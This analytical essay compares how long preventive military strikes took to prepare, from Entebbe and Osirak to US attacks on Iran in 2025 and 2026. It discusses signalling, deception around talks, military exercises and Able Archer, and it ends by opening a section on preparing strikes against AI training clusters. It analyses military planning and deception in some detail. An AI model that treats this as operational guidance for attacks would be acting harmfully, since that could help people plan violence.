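All five known times in the final column are under a day, although the preparations took anywhere from a week to many years. This is unsurprising because leaders usually give the final order after commanders have reported that they are ready, when little work should remain. A president whose ships need three weeks to arrive, for example, orders them to sail and makes the final decision later.

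On February 27, 2026, Trump told reporters at 12:25 p.m. that he had not made a final decision on Iran, according to the Associated Press timeline in Newsday (2026). He gave the order about three hours later on a flight to Texas, where he also asked Republican lawmakers whether he should keep negotiating or strike. They could debate this on the day of the order because the preparation was almost finished. General Caine told reporters that planners had spent months, and in some cases years, refining plans against the targets, according to the Department of War transcript.

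The time from order to strike therefore mainly shows that an attacker was ready when its leader decided. For Libya, even the date of the order is unclear, because Reagan approved a strike around April 9, 1986, while officials were still choosing targets and asking European governments for permission to fly over their territory.

### One operation, five starting points

The US attack of June 2025 shows how much a strike's measured speed depends on when the count begins. Israel started bombing Iran on June 13. While at the G7 summit in Canada, which he left on June 16, Trump ordered the Pentagon to begin final planning. On June 17 he met his national security team and asked about the plans, the risks and the reliability of the bunker-busting bombs. A US official told Axios that the military was sure the attack would work.

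On Friday afternoon, June 20, Trump gave Defense Secretary Hegseth permission to launch the bombers, and they left Missouri several hours later. On Saturday afternoon, aides told Trump that the bombers were about to go into full radio silence, after which he could no longer recall them, and he gave the final go-ahead. The bombs fell at about 6:45 p.m. Washington time, or 2:15 a.m. on Sunday in Iran, according to the U.S. Air Force's *'Historically Successful' Strike on Iranian Nuclear Site Was 15 Years in the Making*.

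| Starting point | Time until the first bombs |
|---|---|
| An American officer begins studying Fordow, 2009 | About 16 years |
| Israel's first attack, June 13 | 9 days |
| Trump's order to begin final planning, by June 16 | 5 to 6 days |
| Permission to launch the bombers, June 20 | A little over a day |
| Final go-ahead, June 21 | A few hours |

Caine also said the operation went from strategic planning to execution "in just a matter of weeks" (U.S. Air Force, *Hegseth, Caine Laud Success of U.S. Strike on Iran Nuke Sites*). If he meant this literally, the planning began before Israel attacked.

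The order came in stages, and Trump could still have canceled the attack after each one except the last, so the bombers could fly most of the way while he was still deciding. This overlap probably saved more than half a day compared with the simple formula, which adds decision time and execution time together.

Officials disagree even about when Trump decided to attack. An Israeli official told Axios that when Trump said on Thursday he would make up his mind within two weeks, he had already decided and knew exactly when the attack would happen. A US official insisted that Trump was willing to abort at any minute. Both had reasons to prefer their version, since the Israeli account makes the public statement look like a deliberate trick, while the American one makes the diplomacy look sincere. The times of takeoff and impact are much more certain because they don't depend on what anyone was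 thinking.

### Entebbe: a plan made in a week

The rescue at Entebbe shows that speed does not strictly require advance preparation. On June 27, 1976, two Palestinians and two Germans hijacked an Air France flight from Tel Aviv to Paris after a stop in Athens. They took it to Entebbe airport in Uganda, about 2,500 miles from Israel, where the dictator Idi Amin supported them. Israel had no plan for such a rescue and no forces nearby.

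The hijackers released most of the passengers who were neither Israeli nor Jewish, and Israeli officers questioned some of them in Paris about the guards and the building. On July 1 the Israeli government announced that it would negotiate, and the hijackers extended their deadline to July 4. The assault force rehearsed on a rough mock-up of the terminal on the night of July 2. Four C-130 transport aircraft took off the next afternoon, and the cabinet approved the operation only when the planes were already in the air. The first landed at about 11 p.m. The commandos freed 102 hostages. Three hostages and the commander of the assault team, Yonatan Netanyahu, died in the raid.

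Israel had nevertheless done much useful preparation for other reasons. Its main commando unit had trained for years to free hostages, and its air force owned transport aircraft that could fly that far. An Israeli construction company had worked on the terminal and still had drawings. Israeli officers had trained Uganda's armed forces until 1972, so some of them knew the airport. Kenya let the aircraft refuel in Nairobi on the way home.

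The Entebbe raid and the American attempt to rescue hostages in Iran four years later both depended on long flights, secrecy and a surprise landing at night. The Israelis could use people who already worked together, whereas the Americans had to create and train a new force, which took months. General readiness seems to have replaced a specific plan at Entebbe. The hostages there were also held at an airport, so the rescuers could land next to the building, while the hostages in Tehran were in the middle of a hostile city.

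Luck makes Entebbe look like stronger evidence than it is. If the hijackers had kept to their first deadline, a force that needed six and a half days would have been too late. The raid is famous because the improvisation worked, so we can't infer from it how often improvised operations fail.

### Afghanistan: 26 days without an invasion plan

The war in Afghanistan began 26 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Pentagon reportedly had no ready plan for invading the country. It did have options for striking al-Qaeda, the group behind the attacks, with cruise missiles and bombers, according to the 9/11 Commission's final report (2004). President George W. Bush approved the new war plan at meetings on September 21 and October 2, according to the commission.

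Before attacking Afghanistan in 2001, the United States needed time for more than writing a plan. In *Bush at War* (2002), the journalist Bob Woodward describes long discussions about rescue helicopters. Commanders did not want to send crews over Afghanistan until they had a nearby base for rescue missions, and Uzbekistan agreed to provide one only in early October. Bush had also publicly demanded on September 20 that the Taliban, who ruled most of the country, hand over al-Qaeda's leaders, and he had to give them some time to respond.

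The United States already had forces, bases and contacts it could use. The carrier *Enterprise*, which had just finished its tour in the region, turned back. Heavy bombers could use Diego Garcia, a British island in the Indian Ocean, and B-2s could fly from Missouri. The CIA had old contacts among the Afghan militias fighting the Taliban, and its first team arrived in Afghanistan on September 26.

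The opening attack was also small. About 40 strike aircraft and 50 cruise missiles hit 31 targets on the first night, whereas US forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war. The first American special forces team to join the Afghan militias arrived on October 19, 12 days after the bombing started. The 26 days are therefore a good measure of how long it took to begin bombing a country with weak air defenses, but not of how long it took to prepare the campaign that toppled the Taliban.

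An attacker with capable forces can therefore move fast without a plan for the specific target, provided those forces are able to destroy the target. Such forces could not destroy Fordow until the GBU-57 existed.

### What each part saved

The cases give a rough idea of which missing preparation costs the most time, although nobody can rerun an operation with one part removed.

Developing a special weapon in advance mattered in few cases but could save the most time. Of the eight operations, only the US attack of June 2025 clearly depended on such a weapon, which had taken about seven years to develop. Israel destroyed the reactors in Iraq and Syria with ordinary bombs because both stood above ground.

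Having forces already in place saved time in more of the cases, usually weeks. In early 2026, the forces for a long campaign took about a month to assemble, so moving them can account for up to two-thirds of the 45 days between January 14 and the attack. The rest went to talks, coordination with Israel and waiting for the right day. In April 2017, two American destroyers were already in the eastern Mediterranean when Syrian aircraft killed dozens of people with nerve gas at Khan Shaykhun. Less than three days later, the ships fired 59 cruise missiles at the aircraft's base. The voyage alone could have taken longer than that if they had been in the Atlantic.

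A finished plan seems to save more time when the operation is larger. Israeli officers needed under a week to plan the Entebbe raid, and the attack on the Syrian air base used one type of weapon against one site. To attack a thousand targets, planners have to study them for years and coordinate hundreds of aircraft.

Rehearsal took one night at Entebbe. The rehearsals of 1979 and 1980 took months, mainly because the crews had never worked together. For established units, rehearsal was seldom the longest task. It probably helped mainly by improving the chance of success, which the table doesn't measure.

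Because the tasks overlap, these savings can't be added together. They are also a poor guide to strikes in the middle of a war. In July 2026 the US military sent Trump a new plan for attacks on Iran every afternoon for almost two weeks. He approved each one, and the attacks followed within hours, according to Axios' *Trump ordered military not to conduct strikes in Iran Friday*. Forces that had bombed the same country the night before needed almost no new preparation.

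### Osirak: ready before the order

Readiness does not guarantee a strike. In 1976 Iraq bought the Osirak research reactor from France, and Israeli leaders feared it would produce plutonium for bombs. Israel lacked an ideal aircraft for the long flight until July 1980, when it received its first F-16s. In October 1980 the cabinet voted 10 to 6 to attack and left the date to Prime Minister Menachem Begin and a few colleagues.

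The pilots practiced long flights at low altitude. By May 10, 1981, they were preparing to take off when Begin postponed the attack. Opposition leader Shimon Peres had learned of the plan, which meant the secret had spread, and had written to urge Begin not to go ahead. Eight F-16s bombed the reactor on June 7, protected by six F-15s, and all the planes returned safely.

Israel had therefore been ready at least four weeks before it struck, and possibly much longer. The delay from May to June, and at least part of the delay before May, came from the decision to strike rather than from preparation. Begin's government said that Iraq would start the reactor that summer and that bombing it afterward could spread radioactive material over Baghdad, so he could delay the strike only until the reactor started up.

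In March 2007, Israeli intelligence obtained photographs from inside a building in eastern Syria that showed a reactor under construction. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President Bush to bomb it, and Bush declined in July. Israel attacked in September. Israel spent some of those six months on intelligence and planning, but Olmert also spent part of them waiting for Bush's answer.

### Strikes called off in 2026

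On June 11, 2026, Trump canceled an attack on Iran three hours before it was due to begin, saying that the parties had agreed on a deal. US officials told NBC that Navy ships had already adjusted their operations and readied their munitions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US army was reportedly only hours from striking Iran*. The military had carried out a very similar attack the day before, so there is little doubt that it could have carried out this one. The same officials said the military had kept plans ready for months to strike and invade Kharg Island, the site of an Iranian oil terminal, but that Trump had never approved them.

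Israel National News' *The jets were waiting* (2026), citing Ynet, reports that Netanyahu also aborted a large retaliatory strike on Iran that week under pressure from Trump, who wanted to protect nuclear talks.

Threats are easier to count than finished preparations. Lidman (2026), in *Trump frequently announces he's halting strikes in Iran. But they keep happening*, lists several occasions between April and August when Trump threatened or planned attacks and then called them off. Some of these, such as the disputed May strike, are weak evidence that a force was ready.

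The largest canceled attack was a 10-to-14-day campaign that Central Command had prepared by late July. Trump pulled back from escalation twice, about a week apart, and accounts sometimes merge the two decisions.

The first came on Friday, July 24. Trump had told Axios the day before that "we are all set for it." Ynet's *Trump holds off major Iran escalation after Pentagon warns of interceptor shortage* (2026) reports that Caine privately advised that large-scale combat was feasible, despite his concern about interceptors. Few people in Trump's inner circle, if any, thought a much larger campaign would be wise. Trump also refused the military's routine plan for that night, which was similar to the 13 he had approved. The forces and the plan had barely changed since the day before, so the difference was Trump's decision.

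By July 30 Trump was again considering the long campaign, and an official described him as "in an escalatory mood", according to i24NEWS's *US weighs a 10 to 14 day air campaign against Iran*. On July 31 the Wall Street Journal reported that he had ordered an attack as soon as that weekend (summarized in Dlouhy, *Trump orders Iran attack as soon as this weekend, WSJ says*, 2026). CBS News said he had not given final approval, and The Jerusalem Post carried both versions. On Saturday night, August 1, he announced that he had canceled the attack, according to Axios' *Trump cancels Iran attack, citing progress in negotiations* (2026).

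Alhurra describes the process as 78 hours of planning, allied pressure and last-minute diplomacy. It muddles the dates by putting the announcement on a Friday and starting the story with the July 24 meeting, eight days before the announcement. Counting back 78 hours from Saturday night gives the afternoon of Wednesday, July 29, which fits the reports of a renewed discussion that week. The figure can only describe the last round of planning, because Central Command already had plans for a larger campaign.

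Trump had several reasons to call off the attack. Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman called him on Saturday to express concern about it. Iranian media had published a list of oil and gas sites in the Gulf states and Israel that Iran might hit in return. The New Arab's *Why did Trump cancel his attack on Iran?* (2026) reports that the head of US European Command had warned that without another destroyer he would have to choose between defending Israel and defending the United States. US officials disagreed about which reason was decisive.

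The canceled campaign is imperfect evidence that a ready force can stay unused, because preparation was arguably incomplete. The attacking force was ready, but the defenses were short of interceptors. The attack of June 11 is better evidence because it was small and familiar. Osirak is better still, because the same force carried out nearly the same plan four weeks later.

### The plans nobody sees

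The canceled strikes of 2026 became public because Trump announced them and officials talked to reporters. Most governments say nothing about an attack they decide against, so few unused plans appear in a list of known operations. If ten plans go unused for every one that leads to a strike, readiness is a much weaker predictor of a strike than the table suggests.

The missing cases could also bias the comparison in the other direction. Some governments may have wanted to strike but given up because they could not get ready in time. Including these failures would make preparation look more important, but they are even less likely to become public than a canceled attack.

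Most of the timelines come from participants, who have reputations to protect. Officers like to stress years of careful work, and politicians a bold decision. A senior official told Axios that the June 2025 attack "wasn't a Pentagon operation" but "a Donald Trump operation", and claimed that Trump had chosen both the plans and the day. Caine gave much of the credit to the two officers who had studied Fordow. Both accounts could be partly true, but they suggest very different reasons for the attack's speed.

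All eight operations were also American or Israeli. Both countries have excellent air forces and officials who speak relatively freely, and most of their targets had weak air defenses. The pattern may not hold for a country with fewer aircraft, or for an attack on a major power.

### Can readiness lead to war?

The decision to attack and the preparation for it can affect each other. A leader may become more willing to attack because the force is ready, and military chiefs may delay preparation because they oppose the attack.

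In 2012, the Israeli television program *Uvda* reported that Netanyahu and his defense minister, Ehud Barak, had told the military in 2010 to raise its readiness for a possible attack on Iran's nuclear sites. The chief of staff, Gabi Ashkenazi, and the head of Mossad, Meir Dagan, objected strongly. According to Barak, Ashkenazi replied that the capability did not exist. Ashkenazi disputed this and said he had prepared the option, though he thought using it would be a mistake.

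The program also reported that Ashkenazi considered the alert itself dangerous. He compared it to an accordion, which makes music even when someone is only playing around with it. Iran might notice the preparations and respond, which could draw Israel into a war it had not decided to fight. Barak disagreed, saying that a few hours or days of high readiness would not force Israel to attack.

The two men's accounts of the capability can't both be right, and outsiders can't check which is. The word "ready" may have meant different things to them. An air force that can reach Iran and drop bombs may still be unable to do enough damage or protect the country afterward. A chief of staff who thinks an attack is foolish also has a reason to set a higher standard for readiness than a minister who wants one. The fact that the attack did not happen doesn't show whether the lack of capability or the security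 chiefs' opposition prevented it.

The opposite concern arose in February 2026, when critics said the American build-up had become an argument for war. According to Mazzetti and colleagues, Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued at a briefing for congressional leaders on February 24 that Israel was determined to act and that Iran would then attack American bases whoever had struck first, so the United States should join in. Some Democrats considered this circular, because the build-up could itself prompt Iran to strike, and the administration would then cite that danger as its reason to attack.

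The charge has some merit. Thousands of additional troops within range of Iranian missiles gave Iran more targets, and keeping them there made waiting expensive. Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, said publicly that Trump was curious why Iran had not given in under so much naval pressure. Once a threat on that scale has failed, a leader may feel that sending the ships home would look weak. According to Newsday, officials told congressional staff in March that US intelligence had not suggested Iran was preparing to strike first, so the build-up is a poor justification for attacking.

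It is less clear that the build-up caused the attack. Trump may have sent the ships because he already leaned toward war. Barbara Leaf, a former senior diplomat for the Middle East, thought so, and said the second carrier was "evidence of war planning" and that he didn't need it for bargaining. If so, his leaning toward war led to both the build-up and the attack. Trump also called off attacks in June and August while a large American force was still in the region. Its readiness made those attacks possible at short notice but did not push him into them.

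### The options on the menu

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison argued that existing routines also influence a decision more subtly, before the leader makes it. In his account, leaders choose among options that large organizations can carry out, and those are mostly the ones the organizations have already planned and practiced.

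In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy and several advisers at first favored a "surgical" air strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force offered a much larger attack of about 500 sorties, which also covered airfields and other military sites. Its planners had worked from existing contingency plans for a war with Cuba, in which the air attack would precede an invasion. They warned that even this attack might miss some missiles.

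Part of the difficulty was that the Air Force classified the missiles as mobile, so its planners assumed that the Soviets might move some before the bombers arrived. Civilian analysts later found that moving them would take days, which made a smaller strike more practical. By then Kennedy had chosen a naval blockade, and in Allison's account, the routine classification had helped to rule out an option he wanted.

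Critics think Allison gave routines too much weight. The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in 1972 that presidents choose the people who run these organizations and can overrule them when an issue matters enough. Kennedy questioned the military's advice closely and rejected the air strike that most of his generals wanted. Later research also disputed some of Allison's details about the blockade. These objections don't refute his narrower point that a president can reject every available plan but can't order one that nobody has prepared and expect it to work the same day.

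The build-up of early 2026 fits this narrower point. By late January the military was offering Trump more options than it had two weeks earlier, including raids by American troops on sites inside Iran. When Vance later argued for a large attack, Trump could take the advice because the forces for it had arrived.

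## How the other side sees and answers preparations

A build-up gives leaders more options, but the rival can see much of it. In January 2026 Iran noticed American forces moving and contacted Washington before any bombing. Visible preparations may persuade a rival to give way, but they also give it time to protect the target.

### What a rival can usually see

Ship and aircraft movements are the hardest preparations to hide, and governments sometimes want the rival to see them. On January 14, when Trump seemed about to attack Iran, the Pentagon publicized the arrival of a destroyer in the Persian Gulf, according to Strobel and colleagues.

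| Preparation | What a rival can usually see | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ships, fighters and tankers | Their arrival and rough numbers | Their orders |
| Air defenses and evacuations | New batteries, people leaving a base | Whether the other side plans to attack or expects to be attacked |
| Large exercises | Place, size and often the dates | Which real plan the crews are practicing |
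| Weapons tests | That the weapon exists and roughly what it does | Its exact performance and settings |
| Target folders | Almost nothing | Which sites analysts are studying, and how well |
| Agents and cyber access | Nothing, unless someone finds them | Their location and purpose |

Even visible steps can be hard to interpret. A satellite photograph of al-Udeid air base emptying would have looked much the same in June 2025 and January 2026, although the reasons for leaving differed. On June 23, 2025, American commanders moved most people off the base because they had signs that Iran was about to attack it. About 44 American soldiers with two Patriot batteries stayed to defend it, General Caine said in a briefing transcribed in Iran Watch's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Joint Chiefs of Staff Chairman* (2025). In January 2026 staff were again told to leave, this time because Trump might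 attack and Iran might hit back.

A rival can also see many signs of an attack and still be surprised. Before Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, the UN's nuclear agency had censured Iran, American forces had moved, and Israeli air activity had increased. Just Security's *The Israeli Strike on Iran the U.S. Saw Coming, but Couldn't Stop* (2025) attributes Iran's surprise partly to overconfidence and a belief that Israel would not act without the United States. The article appeared on the day of the attack, too early for outsiders to know much about Iranian leaders' thinking.

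A simpler explanation is that Iran had seen similar signs many times before. Suppose a rival watches for 50 weeks and is attacked in one of them. It sees alarming movements that week, but also in 10 of the others. The chance that an alarming week brings an attack is then 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. The rival would be right to worry, but it could hardly keep its leaders in bunkers for all 11 weeks.

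### When protection looks like a threat

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains why even defensive steps can alarm a rival, a problem Jervis called the security dilemma. Bars on a house's windows alarm only burglars, but many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe.

One of Jervis's examples is the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could cut off German trade and colonies. When Germany built a large fleet, British foreign secretary Edward Grey told the king that this fleet could allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that Germany intended its fleet for use against Britain, but he argues that the British often overlooked how much their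 own navy threatened Germany.

The dilemma is weaker when others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, but defensive weapons can also help prepare an attack. A shortage of defenses such as Patriot batteries was one of the reasons for caution in January 2026, so each new battery made an American attack easier to order. Iran had reason to worry about the batteries even though they couldn't hit anything in Tehran and their crews were there only to protect bases.

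The security dilemma, in which states alarm each other without meaning to, explains only part of the 2026 build-up, because by late February the United States and Israel really were preparing to attack. It applies better to contingency planning, when a government prepares for a war it may never choose.

Jervis also argues that vulnerable states react more strongly. A state that could survive a surprise attack can wait to see what its rival does, but one that couldn't may have to act on the first ambiguous sign. Good preparation by an attacker could therefore tempt the target to fire its missiles before it loses them. This apparently didn't happen in February 2026, since American intelligence had not suggested that Iran was preparing to strike first. But Iran was much weaker than its opponents, and a first strike would probably have started the war it wanted to avoid.

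### Threats that cost something

Any government can threaten an attack, so a rival has little reason to believe words alone. A threat is more convincing if the government backs it with an action that a bluffer would be unwilling to take. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of these costly signals. Leaders *sink costs* when they spend money in advance, for example by mobilizing troops. They *tie their hands* when they make a public commitment that would embarrass them at home if they broke it.

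Trump did both in early 2026. On January 13 he promised Iranian protesters that help was on its way. Vice President Vance argued that Trump had drawn a red line and had to enforce it, which is the pressure that tying one's hands is meant to create, but Trump held back the next day. He then sent carriers and fighter squadrons, which was very expensive whether or not they ever attacked.

In Fearon's mathematical model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. Fearon recognizes that the real world doesn't always fit, and calls this a puzzle. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilization both costs money and improves the chance of winning a war, which makes fighting more attractive. In his model, bluffing is possible.

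Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two kinds of cost to sunk costs and tied hands. *Installment costs* fall due later, such as the upkeep of a foreign base. *Reducible costs* are paid at once, but the sender can recover some of them by carrying out the threat. In Quek's experiments, sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs made a threat more credible only when the costs were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low.

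If governments react like Quek's participants, sending one extra destroyer would persuade nobody, while keeping two or three carriers near Iran for months might. They may well not react that way, since a cabinet has far more at stake than an experiment's participants.

A credible threat can still fail. After the attack, an Israeli intelligence official told Axios that the Iranians "were arrogant and thought he wouldn't take action," but this is an attacker's opinion. Iran's leaders may instead have believed the threat and disliked the terms. According to US officials, Washington offered free nuclear fuel if Iran gave up enrichment, and Iran refused. Iran also refused to discuss its missiles.

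### What to reveal and what to hide

Some capabilities stop working once the rival understands them, unlike a carrier, which remains useful after the rival has seen it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives the example of American efforts to track Soviet missile submarines. The United States was very good at this in the 1960s and kept its ability secret. A spy ring later told the Soviets, who took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover some of the ability they had lost.

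Such capabilities are hard to use as a deterrent. The rival can't fear a capability it doesn't know about, and it may not believe a claim without evidence. But that evidence may show the rival how to respond.

Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could replace it and if the rival would have trouble countering it. Their 2017 essay gives an example of concealment and one of disclosure. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a program called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet military communications. The Americans kept it secret because it was probably unique and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration revealed that it had been listening to Soviet air defense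 radio. The United States had other ways of collecting such information, and the Soviets would have needed a lot of time and money to change their radio system.

A government can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Green and Long think the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviets learn that the technology worked but feeding them false details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. Some of this history comes from spies and former officials, so its details are less certain than the general argument.

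Secrecy also makes a capability harder for its owner to use. In some classified war games, players who lacked clearance for secret weapons had to trust that they existed and would work. One American wargamer called these weapons "magic pixie dust." Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that a weapon may perform badly if its users never get to practice with it under realistic conditions.

The case for hiding the GBU-57 was mixed. Only the United States had such a bomb, which was a reason to keep it secret, but the most reliable defense was to dig deeper, which takes years, so revealing it was less risky. The Air Force publicized the bomb's weight and purpose and kept the details of its performance secret. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that a state may also reveal a capability to make rivals spend money on defenses against it.

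### Caine's warning

Target study is normally among the best-hidden preparations, but Caine chose to discuss it at the June 2025 briefing. After describing the long study of Fordow, he warned that adversaries "should know" that other officers at the same agency were studying other targets and would keep doing so.

The warning was clearly deliberate. Caine addressed it to adversaries "around the world" and named no country or site, so any government with a deeply buried facility could wonder whether he meant theirs. He said the United States knew the dimensions of the concrete covers at Fordow but refused to give them. When a reporter asked about publishing the intelligence assessment, he said he wanted to be open but had to protect capabilities the military might need again. In Green and Long's terms, he revealed the capability and hid much of how it worked.

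The warning was only a statement, but the attack four days earlier had made it more believable. The briefing also carried a risk, because Caine described what the officers had watched at Fordow, and other governments can use that to decide what to conceal. No public evidence shows whether any of them changed their behavior because of the briefing.

### How Iran adapted

Iran covered Fordow's ventilation shafts with concrete in the nine days between Israel's first attack and the American one. Because the war had begun, the covers are poor evidence that Iran had detected American planning. They show how quickly a defender can act once it believes a threat is real, though American planners still had time to adjust.

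The trucks at Fordow's entrance may have mattered more. A reporter at the briefing said satellite photographs had shown more than a dozen of them two days before the attack. Hegseth replied that he knew of no intelligence that anything had been moved. Iran could have been using the trucks to remove uranium or equipment, or to bring earth to block the tunnels. If it did remove uranium, it protected the part of its program that was hardest to replace.

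When Iran saw American forces moving in January 2026, it responded with diplomacy. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi texted Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff, and a person close to the administration told Strobel and colleagues that the message "kind of also defused the situation." A US official said intelligence confirmed the next day that Iran had not carried out the executions it had canceled. An American force too small for a long campaign had apparently helped win a concession, though it may have been a minor one, since Iran could have executed the prisoners later.

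Iran almost certainly saw the build-up in February, and a US official told Axios that American negotiators had explicitly warned of strikes if talks made no progress. The attackers worried most that Khamenei would retreat to his underground bunker. An Axios article that mentioned a possible assassination made the planners anxious, but Khamenei kept to his routine. On Saturday morning he met his advisers above ground, while two other groups of officials met elsewhere in Tehran. The attack hit all three meetings.

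Iran's leaders knew that an attack was possible, but not the day or the hour, and they probably did not expect one in daylight. Israel and the United States had both begun their June 2025 attacks at night, so a morning meeting may have seemed safe. This is an inference from the leaders' actions, and the attack killed some of the people who could have confirmed it.

Digging is a slower response. In September 2025 the Washington Post reported that satellite images showed increased construction at Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz. Analysts estimated that its halls could be 260 to 330 feet deep, possibly deeper than those at Fordow. Iran began the site several years before the American attack, so only the later work could be a response to it. If the estimates are right, the halls are well below the roughly 200 feet at which the GBU-57 is meant to explode, and an attacker might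 again need a new weapon.

### Decoys and talks

Attackers can also use decoys to mislead the rival. On June 21, 2025, seven B-2s flew east from Missouri toward Iran while others flew west as decoys, according to Gordon. The departure of so many large bombers from an American base would have been hard to hide, and the decoys gave observers an obvious but wrong explanation for it.

Israel had used political deception before its own attack that month. Riboua describes it in *How Israel's Operation Rising Lion Dismantled Iran from Within*, a report from the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank. According to the report, the security cabinet met to approve the attack under the pretense of discussing hostages in Gaza. Netanyahu's office leaked that he would attend his son's wedding, and his team let rumors of a quarrel with Trump spread. Riboua admires the operation and presents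 it as a model of deception, so the report may exaggerate how much these tricks achieved.

Riboua also calls a round of nuclear talks planned in Oman "fictitious." Just Security says the talks were scheduled for two days after the attack and that Iran canceled them. Iran would not have needed to cancel talks that nobody intended to hold, so the meeting was probably real, though Israel could still have used it as cover.

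The talks in Geneva in February 2026 are harder to judge. A week before the meeting, the United States and Israel had agreed on a possible date for the attack. According to Axios, Witkoff and Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, already suspected no deal was possible, but their presence kept the Iranians believing in diplomacy. Three American and Israeli officials insisted the talks were not a complete ruse at first. An Israeli official said Trump would have stopped the attack if Iran had accepted his terms. Trump may well have preferred a deal and still benefited from the false sense of safety the talks created.

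Using talks this way can make later talks harder. After Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, American and Iranian negotiators did not meet again until early February 2026. About three weeks after that meeting, the United States and Israel attacked. Iran now has reason to treat an invitation to talk as a possible warning of attack. It also has less reason to make concessions, because a threat works only if the other side believes that giving in will prevent the strike.

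Araghchi's text message helped calm a crisis within hours, but only because the Americans took it seriously. Such messages will be much less useful if each side expects the other to use them as cover.

Iran and the United States negotiated again later in 2026 despite the deception, and Trump cited those talks when he called off attacks. Iran may have agreed to talk because it saw no better alternative. It's also impossible to separate the effect of the deception from that of the bombing, which would have made talks difficult even if Washington had announced it in advance.

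### Do military exercises provoke a response?

Researchers have few preventive strikes to compare but many military exercises. *Deterrence and Restraint* (Kuo and Blankenship, 2022) reports that a new multinational exercise begins every 8.9 days on average. Much of the research concerns Korea, where the United States and South Korea have held regular joint exercises since 1976. North Korea often calls these exercises rehearsals for an invasion.

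*War Games* (D'Orazio 2012) tested whether joint US and South Korean exercises make North Korea more aggressive. Using records of events that software had extracted from millions of news reports, D'Orazio counted North Korea's hostile statements and actions toward the two allies in each week from 1998 to 2010. They did not rise systematically around the exercises, even the more intense ones. D'Orazio suggests that North Korea is hostile so much of the time that its reaction to an exercise doesn't stand out. It also usually knows about the exercises in advance.

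CSIS's *How Provocative Are U.S.-ROK Exercises?* reached a similar conclusion with a different method. It compared relations before, during and after the spring exercises from 2005 to 2016. Whether relations were good or bad beforehand, they stayed that way, which the study called a "null effect." But small provocations became more common after 2009, when the exercises grew to several weeks. Part of that increase may be due to the longer exercises themselves, because more incidents will fall within a longer period even if North Korea behaves no differently.

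Bernhardt and Sukin (2021), in *Joint Military Exercises and Crisis Dynamics on the Korean Peninsula*, disagree. Using new data on exercises and on North Korea's behavior, including missile and nuclear tests, they find that North Korea systematically responds to exercises with aggression, and responds more strongly to those that pose a greater threat.

These results could differ because the researchers measured different things. A weekly count of hostile events can hide one important missile test among dozens of angry statements. D'Orazio's data also end in 2010, before Kim Jong-un took power, and CSIS found that provocations during exercises grew more intense under him. There is therefore fairly good evidence that exercises can provoke smaller responses, at least for recent years in Korea, but only weak evidence that they change the overall relationship.

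Kuo and Blankenship looked beyond Korea to pairs of countries from 1973 to 2003. They found that exercises in general did not escalate conflicts, and that exercises between formal allies made escalation less likely. They argue that an alliance deters the rival and also restrains its members from starting a fight.

Governments don't hold exercises at random, which is a problem for all such comparisons. In July 2010, for example, the United States and South Korea held one because North Korea had sunk a South Korean warship. An exercise that follows a crisis may seem to cause hostility that was already there. Routine exercises are also an imperfect guide to preparations for a strike, since the rival has usually seen them before and knows when they will end. Israel's flight across Syria in March 2025 more closely resembled preparation for a strike.

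### Able Archer

Averages can't rule out a rare exercise that nearly starts a war. Some historians believe Able Archer 83 was one. In November 1983, NATO staffs practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in a war with the Soviet Union. They moved few troops, but relations were already very bad. The United States was about to place new nuclear missiles in West Germany, and Soviet intelligence officers abroad had orders to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack.

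During the exercise, Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the senior US Air Force intelligence officer in Europe, noticed unusual activity and advised against raising the American alert in response. The exercise ended without incident.

American officials later disagreed about how dangerous it had been. A 1984 intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent war. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel with access to secret files, criticized that judgment and said the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" without meaning to.

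Historians still disagree about how dangerous Able Archer was. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Simon Miles used Soviet bloc records to argue that the bloc's leaders did not expect an attack and that their intelligence services understood Able Archer was an exercise. Nate Jones, who published many of the declassified documents in *Able Archer 83* (2016), takes the danger more seriously. There is strong evidence that some Soviet forces went on alert, but an alert can be an ordinary precaution. The evidence that leaders in Moscow feared an attack is much weaker, and many of their records remain closed. Even if the alert was only a precaution, it could have been dangerous for Perroots to recommend matching it, because Soviet observers would then have seen real American forces getting ready during a nuclear war exercise.

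## What preparing to strike AI training clusters would require

No government has publicly admitted preparing to strike a rival's AI training clusters, the large groups of linked chips that companies use to train their models. Policy analysts have begun to ask what such an attack would require, partly because of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any such project. The evidence is much thinner than for Fordow or Osirak, and consists mainly of think-tank studies, one quantitative model and Iran's attacks on commercial data centers in March 2026.

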